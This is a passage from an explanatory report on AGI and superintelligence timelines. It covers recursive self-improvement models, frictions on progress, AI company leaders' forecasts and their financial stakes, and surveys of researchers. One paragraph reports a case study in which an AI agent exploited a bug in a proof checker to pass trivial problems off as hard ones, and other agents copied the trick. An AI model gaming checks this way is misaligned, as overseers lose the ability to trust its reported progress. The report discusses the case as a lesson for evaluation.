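The best evidence on r comes from the history of AI research. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the resulting improvement in software in three subfields. Their central estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. All three are above 1, which suggests that progress would accelerate after full automation.

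Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values at which progress slows down. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings would take about 17 months if r were 2.71 and 135 years if it were 0.38.

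The average λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas in the standard economic model λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. The value of r could still be right, since a lower λ might come with a lower β. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

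A more serious problem is that the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress the estimates attribute to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of computing power but fairly small ones at low levels. In a software-only explosion, hardware would hardly change, so the true r would be lower than the historical estimate.

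Other errors could push the estimate up or down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in a field, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting these might raise r. Economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

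The current central estimates favour acceleration, but the bias from growing computing power could be large enough to reverse that result. Better estimates will probably require data from inside AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) lists surveys and field experiments at leading laboratories among the work still to do.

### What could slow the process down

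Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress from AGI to superintelligence, and factors that could offset each one. They regard the size of each friction as an open question.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Good training data grows too slowly | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data |
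| Rising costs | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods stop improving | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More efficient AI researchers with better hypotheses |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form new concepts | Groups of AIs, learning from direct interaction with the world |
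| Evaluation problem | Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | AI that creates tests and assists human graders |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Commercial and military competition |

A long-standing objection to an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from buying more hardware. With only the threefold annual gain from better algorithms, the same increase would take about two years and seven months, still much less than the roughly half a century it took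 with human researchers.

In the feedback model, β already accounts for research getting harder, so subtracting that difficulty from an estimate of r would count it twice. The objection has to be that r is below 1 or won't stay above 1 for long. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth, which an r above 1 produces, is a strong assumption. Such growth can't last forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits, and r must fall below 1 before then.

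How much Thorstad's point matters depends on when r falls. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, and that r is 1.5 for five doublings and 0.7 for the next five. All ten doublings then take roughly 60 months, compared with 40 if r stays at 1.5. Progress is already so fast when r falls that it takes a while to slow down. Thorstad's point matters more if r falls after one or two doublings, or if superintelligence requires many more than ten.

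A shortage of computing power for experiments could be a bigger obstacle. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing the same computers would each have very little computing power. An analysis by Whitfill and Wu (2025), which Chan and colleagues discuss, suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion.

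The experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions or find improvements that need no experiments. But some ideas work only at large scale, and small tests would miss them. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say settling the question requires more data.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If 10% of the work has to go at human speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if everything else is instantaneous. This limit disappears if AI later automates the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues (2026) modeled both software and hardware research, and found that automating the two fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks would remain or for how long.

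Real-time limits are harder to avoid. The largest training runs can take three months or more, chip factories take years to build, and researchers can't speed up a chemical reaction or a living organism by thinking harder. Ord shows why the time needed for each round of improvement matters. In the simple model with r at 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and he proves that it can't happen if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however much AI improves in each round.

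That allows very rapid acceleration. Suppose every doubling needs a new training run and each run takes at least three months. Ten doublings at an r of 1.5 would then take 49 months instead of 40. If the first doubling took only 4.5 months, the three-month minimum would roughly double the total, from 15 months to 32. In Ord's own scenario, progress speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers, continues for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then levels off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence if, for instance, the best possible neural network is much worse than some unknown alternative.

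Developers can partly avoid the delay of long training runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Physical experiments needn't delay improvements in software, but they would delay much of what people hope to get from superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A superintelligence might design a promising drug in an afternoon and then have to wait years for trial results.

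Recursive self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether each new system is better than the last. This is difficult when systems do work that people can't check. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An automated research programme with a similar bug could record rapid progress when its systems had only become better at cheating.

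### How long after AGI?

The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be anything from months to decades. The times in the table of doublings range from 15 months to 30 years, but they assume that reaching superintelligence takes ten doublings. Nobody knows how many it would take, because nobody knows how software efficiency translates into intelligence.

The answer also depends on how superintelligence is defined. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually everything. A company that could run 20 million copies of an AI researcher as good as human experts might come close to this soon after building the first one, if the copies worked well together and were equally skilled in other fields. If superintelligence instead means a single mind with ideas that no number of human-level minds could produce, running more copies won't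 be enough, and getting there could take much longer.

Chalmers's version of the argument also allows that AI might already be well into the process of improving AI when AGI arrives. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and much of it has clear measures of success. By the time AI reached the human median at tasks such as managing people or understanding video, it might be close to superintelligence.

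If superintelligence takes ten doublings that start only when AGI arrives, AGI would have to come well before the end of 2036 for superintelligence to arrive by then, even with fast feedback. With r at 1.5, AGI would have to arrive by about September 2035 if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, or by about August 2033 if it takes 12 months. With r at 0.7, superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2036 at either starting speed, even if AGI arrived today.

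## What do AI companies and their funders predict, and does money sway them?

The people who run and finance the leading AI companies mostly expect AGI sooner than five to ten years from now. They see unreleased systems and know how their own research is going, so their forecasts deserve attention. They also raise money on the promise of AGI, so most of them gain if investors believe it is near.

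### The forecasts

The table covers six leaders and the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by investors at the venture capital firm Air Street Capital.

| Who | Forecast | What would arrive | Earlier forecast | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Two to three years (October 2026) | All the cognitive abilities of the human brain | Five to ten years (January 2026) | Chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet; runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs |
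| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 50% by 2028 (September 2026) | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks most people do | 50% by 2028 (since 2011) | Co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | One to two years (January 2026) | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | As early as 2026 (October 2024) | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 |
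| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No year given (December 2026) | The "smartest thing" humanity knows of | Confident of knowing how to build AGI (January 2025) | Runs OpenAI, which may go public in 2027 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | AI smarter than any one human | 2025 or 2026 (April 2024) | Controls SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | 2035 (October 2024) | Superintelligence 10,000 times as smart as a human | AGI within ten years (October 2023) | SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI |
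| *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI 2027" | Not stated | – | Its publisher invests in AI companies |

Only Legg gives a probability. The others name a year or a range without saying how sure they are, so nobody can tell whether "two to three years" means a 50% chance or a 90% chance.

DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg both point to about 2028, but they are predicting different things. In The Decoder's December 2025 report, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from "full AGI", which could also devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, inside the five-to-ten-year window.

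Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean roughly full AGI. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 as requiring a system that could come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also wanted it to match people's physical skills. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His forecast is now several years more optimistic than Legg's from December 2025, which used a similar definition.

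Hassabis has also proposed a test, which two sources describe differently. In Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 must work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system has the knowledge of 1901 and must make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Either test would be a clearer milestone than most, although there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a modern model.

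### How the dates have moved

Hassabis has changed his forecast several times in two years.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Mid-2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The first of these comes from Kantrowitz's 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis's forecast moved forward by several years between January and October 2026, but ended up close to where it was in January 2025. News reports that compare only his last two statements make the change look like a steady trend.

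His list of what AI still lacks has changed less than his predicted dates. In January 2025 he named reasoning, planning and long-term memory, and said that systems were too inconsistent. In April 2026 he named continuous learning, memory and reasoning, and still wanted more consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article links his growing confidence to progress in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. He also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, which is a non-financial reason to discount the urgency.

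Legg has hardly changed his forecast. On his blog in late 2011, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated this in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He based the forecast on computing power and data continuing to grow exponentially for decades, an idea he got from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI.

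Legg's forecast date has not changed in 15 years, so it is hard to attribute to recent fundraising. He was already running an AI start-up in 2011, but he made the forecast more than two years before Google bought the company for $650 million. His target may have become easier, though, since he spoke of human-level AI in 2023 and the forecast now refers to "minimal" AGI. He has also distinguished building AGI from using it, saying in March 2024 that practical deployment was "decades away", partly because of cost, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

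Amodei has given the earliest specific dates of the three. Sarma and colleagues report that he said in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which is only months away. His more recent essays discuss the speed of progress without naming a new date.

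Altman has become less specific about AGI. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it. Late that year he told Kantrowitz that the term was underdefined and that he wished people could agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI and was heading for superintelligence. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis at Davos, Hassabis disagreed completely and said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term.

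On 1 December 2026, Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. No agreed test could disprove the claim. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a conference run by Amazon Web Services, which was announcing an expanded partnership to sell OpenAI's models.

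In October 2024, Son forecast superintelligence by 2035 and said it would require about $9 trillion of investment. He has since committed much of SoftBank's money to OpenAI. A forecast like this is also a case for funding, since the predicted outcome depends on investment.

### Is the spending evidence?

Investors can be wrong, but they lose money when they are. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. Sarma and colleagues compare today's spending with that of the 1980s AI boom, when the most ambitious project, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 alone is about 1,450 times that amount.

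But Sarma and colleagues also give reasons not to treat the spending as independent confirmation of the forecasts. The biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending may reinforce each other. Companies may also spend because they fear that a rival will reach AGI first. And a few very large companies have more money than they can find attractive investments for.

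A company could rationally spend $181 billion in a year, about the average the four companies plan to spend, while thinking it very unlikely that the money would bring it AGI. Suppose that one of them thinks getting to AGI first would be worth $2 trillion. Even if its data centres earned nothing in the meantime, a 9% chance that the spending would get it there first would justify the cost. If ordinary customers paid back four-fifths of the cost, a 1.8% chance would be enough. If losing the race would also destroy $1 trillion of the company's existing business, the required chance would fall to 1.2%. The values used here for AGI, customer revenue and lost business are invented.

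The spending is even weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. Companies typically write off AI servers over about five or six years, so a chip they buy in 2026 has to earn back its cost by about 2032. They could expect enough demand from programmers and office workers to recover that cost without AGI. Given their plans, the computing power for larger models will probably be available, which matters for any forecast that relies on scaling.

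Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts the date of AGI. Even so, a high rating for independence is hard to reconcile with their own point about companies confirming their own forecasts. Their report may not be entirely independent either, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the draft, though human researchers directed them and checked the text.

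### The need to raise money

A company that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors that the future will be very different from the present. A forecast that AGI is two to three years away suits this purpose well, because that is soon enough to make investors hurry but far enough off that the company doesn't have to deliver before the next funding round.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It said in its prospectus that each version of Claude, its AI model, directly accelerates the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). A safety researcher would see this as the beginning of recursive self-improvement, and an investor as a reason to expect the company to stay ahead. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* places the listing amid fears of an AI bubble and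 doubts about whether Anthropic's revenue will ever justify its debts. In those conditions, belief that AGI is near could greatly affect the share price.

A greater need for outside money could explain why Amodei predicted an earlier date than Hassabis in January 2026, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap between them later closed. At Davos that month, Amodei predicted Nobel-level AI in one to two years, while Hassabis, whose employer, Google, can pay for research out of advertising profits, said five to ten. Part of the gap came from their definitions, because Hassabis included physical skills and the highest forms of creativity. By October, Hassabis had moved to two to three years, although Google still had its advertising profits.

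Hassabis does have another company to finance, Isomorphic Labs, which Exame reports raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. His AGI forecast shortened at around that time, but he had already given a forecast of three to five years in January 2025, and Isomorphic's value depends on whether its drugs work.

### The AGI clause

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected how Microsoft and OpenAI divided their money. Microsoft's first investment agreement with OpenAI, in 2019, gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny it.

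According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had later added a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Like other definitions based on money, this one could count a narrow product as AGI. It would also exclude a machine that matched people at every mental task if competition kept the machine's price low.

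In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Under terms agreed in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

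OpenAI can therefore no longer end its payments by declaring AGI. It could still benefit from the publicity, but so could any other AI company.

### Who pays for forecasts

Charities have paid for much of the forecasting that doesn't come from companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the most influential early model of AI timelines from its researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. Open Philanthropy was already one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and an earlier date would have made that work seem more urgent, so the forecast doesn't look like one made to please its sponsor.

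The funders, however, had some ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future Fund was a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had bought a stake in Anthropic for about $500 million.

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, including its estimate that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. The fund would pay for arguments in either direction, so sceptics had as much reason to enter as believers. FTX collapsed two months later, before the fund could award the prizes.

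Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023 and gave a top prize to an essay that questioned short timelines. The essay argued that people who expected AI to bring either enormous growth or disaster within 30 years would save less, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates at the time were too low to fit that expectation. The argument is also relevant to capital spending, because it lets readers compare what a few technology companies were doing with what bond investors as a whole seemed to expect.

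A fair contest can't remove every bias, because funders choose the questions and researchers who think AGI is near are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also note that nobody has systematically replicated the main timeline models. Replication would reveal errors whatever the modellers' motives.

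### Three earlier forecasts tied to funding

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It planned to spend ten years building computers that would reason by logical inference, including machines that could converse in ordinary language, translate documents and interpret pictures. The government spent about $400 million. By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel computers and new programming languages for them, but no machine with the abilities promised in the early publicity. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that there was little demand for the special hardware, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

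Partly in response to the Japanese project, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an AI assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It asked for about $600 million for the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion over a decade. The vehicle could follow roads slowly but had trouble with shadows and changing light, and DARPA ended that part of the programme in the late 1980s. The funding did help advance parallel computing and speech recognition.

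Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". He argued that about a decade of sufficient effort could produce AGI and, through it, a beneficial superintelligence. He had a design and a small company, but his funding never came close to that of the Japanese or American programmes. His group released an open-source AI framework in 2008, and his later venture SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017. His work had not produced AGI by 2016 and still has not.

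Goertzel can say the world never tried hard enough, and nobody can prove him wrong. Investors have since put far more money into AI than he ever had, but mostly into large neural networks, which differ from his design. A forecast of "ten years, given enough money" can't be tested unless the forecaster specifies how much money and which method.

The two government programmes are stronger evidence that the need for funding can inflate promises. Each promised ambitious applications because politicians were more likely to fund those than better processors, and each achieved more in computing than in the applications. But people remember these examples because they disappointed. DeepMind also attracted money with the distant goal of AGI, and it later predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for that work. DeepMind's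 backers got something valuable without getting AGI, and that could happen again on a much larger scale.

### How forecasts change what they predict

A forecast can help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which became a target for the whole chip industry because each manufacturer expected the others to meet it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Short AGI timelines may work similarly by drawing money and talented people into the field, which would make the companies' forecasts partly plans.

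This only works if the goal is technically possible. Chip makers knew roughly how to build the next generation of chips, while the Fifth Generation researchers had a plan, a budget and a deadline, but no method that could give a computer common sense. Extra funding will bring AGI forward if the main obstacle is computing power, but will help much less if the obstacle is a missing idea.

Forecasts can also delay what they predict. If governments believe that dangerous AI is two years away, they may restrict it, which would make the forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake.

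### Leaders and staff who want to go slower

If company leaders predicted AGI only to raise money, they would have little reason to ask for limits on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still opposed a pause.

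Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits on 30 November. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that superintelligence should not be allowed to get too far ahead of people. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The next day, Altman told Amazon's customers that progress would accelerate in 2027.

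Some of these companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable.

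Critics find these measures too small or too convenient. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of a year. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

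In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay. The company's prospectus had already described a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, may have caused some of the rise. It also accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

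Asking for regulation can also be good for business. Sarma and colleagues note that the cost of complying with rules favours large companies over start-ups, and a leader who warns that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A call for a pause doesn't prove that the person making it wants to stop. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and launched xAI that July.

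Money less easily explains the behaviour of employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AGI within a few years, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic tried to sell its shares to the public, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, wrote that he and his colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone.

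The leaders of AI companies probably believe their forecasts, but they could still all be too optimistic. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found or join an AI company, and investors are more likely to back founders who sound certain. The leaders' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen without regard to their beliefs.

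## What do researchers and forecasters predict?

Most AI researchers and forecasters are not raising money for an AI company, and as groups they expect AGI later than the company leaders do. Their median dates range from 2033 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from differences in which milestone people have in mind, how the question was worded and when they answered.

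### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest and longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when HLMI will be feasible. Respondents must ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, assume that science continues without major disruption, and consider what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Other respondents answer a similar question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.

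| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source of the dates for the first three rounds, though AI Impacts' first summary of the 2022 round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059 for HLMI. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that round come from a press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

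The median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years when surveyed in 2016 and in 18 years when surveyed in 2024. The median predicted date moved only one year earlier in the first six years. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the following 14 months.

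*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) and the original paper report that the 2023 respondents, taken together, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The respondents therefore saw a 20% chance of HLMI before the five-to-ten-year window opens.

Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Grace and her co-authors asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within a given time after HLMI. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The median respondent also gave about even odds to the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. These answers are in some tension, although faster progress and vastly superior AI aren't quite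 the same thing.

A much smaller survey of 103 published AI researchers found shorter timelines. The online publication Cybernews conducted it between 1 and 9 October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive by October 2031.

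Each respondent picked a period, and someone who picks "three to five years" may be barely more than half sure of it, so the result doesn't mean that researchers give AGI a 66% chance of arriving by then. The sample is also small, and the milestone is much easier than HLMI, since the system needn't be cheap or do every task. More surprisingly, 52% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of respondents must therefore have said both that a breakthrough was needed and that AGI was here or at most five years away. The answers of those who said it was already here are hard to make sense of, but the others may expect the breakthrough soon.

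### Similar questions with very different answers

In 2023, the median predicted date for machines to be able to do all occupations was 69 years later than the date for them to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. In 2024, it was still 56 years later. The gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

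Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This misdescribes the question, in which respondents were explicitly told to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at every task. But in both questions, respondents were told to disregard the advantages of being human.

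Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences in the procedure. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. And before people answered the question about occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about surgeons and the hardest job to automate are likely to give a later date than people who have just read the phrase "every task". The second difference looks like the better explanation, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the order of the questions.

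A smaller comparison makes the inconsistency even plainer. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2033, but the median respondent asked only about the job of an AI researcher gave 5%. For 2043, the answers were 30% and 10%. The chance for that one job should be at least as high as the chance for all human work, which includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so the answers are inconsistent as a group even though no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

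Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name the years in which HLMI will reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It gives the other half a set of years and asks for the probability of HLMI by each. In 2023, the median respondent in the first group said it would take 20 years to reach a 50% chance. The median respondent in the second group gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After combining the answers in each group, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Neither format is obviously right, so the published median blends the two.

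The forecast a survey reports also depends on how the answers are combined. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI within ten years was 18%, but the median, or middle answer, was 10%. At least 15% of respondents gave it no chance, and at least 15% gave it a chance of 50% or more. The confident minority pulls the average up, but how confident they are barely affects the median. Averaging dates distorts the result far more. The mean time until a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

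Each respondent also gives only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve to them. AI Impacts used a type of curve that can pass exactly through two points but not always the third. Adamczewski found one respondent who thought a milestone had a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but whose fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But using better curves changed the overall result only slightly.

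The choice between the tasks question and the occupations question matters far more. News reports have quoted the earlier date much more often. Adamczewski pools the two questions and takes medians, which gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Read this way, the survey that produced "2047" looks like evidence against the five-to-ten-year claim. He isn't very confident in pooling, and he has very little confidence that medians are better than averages. But if the two questions describe the same event, there is no good reason to report only the earlier date.

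### Who answers, and when

The AI Impacts surveys reach a far wider group than company leaders, but only 17% of the people invited replied in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This could skew the results. If a third of all researchers expected HLMI within 20 years, and they replied twice as often as everyone else because the subject interested them more, they would make up half of the respondents. The survey would then report a median of 20 years, although two-thirds of the field expected it to take longer.

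Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from factors such as career stage, but it doesn't show what people who never answered think. The mix of respondents also still matters. In all of the first three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in 30 years and the second in 74.

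Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that the survey is likely to under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger describe interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading laboratories. As with company leaders, this difference may reflect inside knowledge, self-selection or both, and 25 interviews are too few to separate them.

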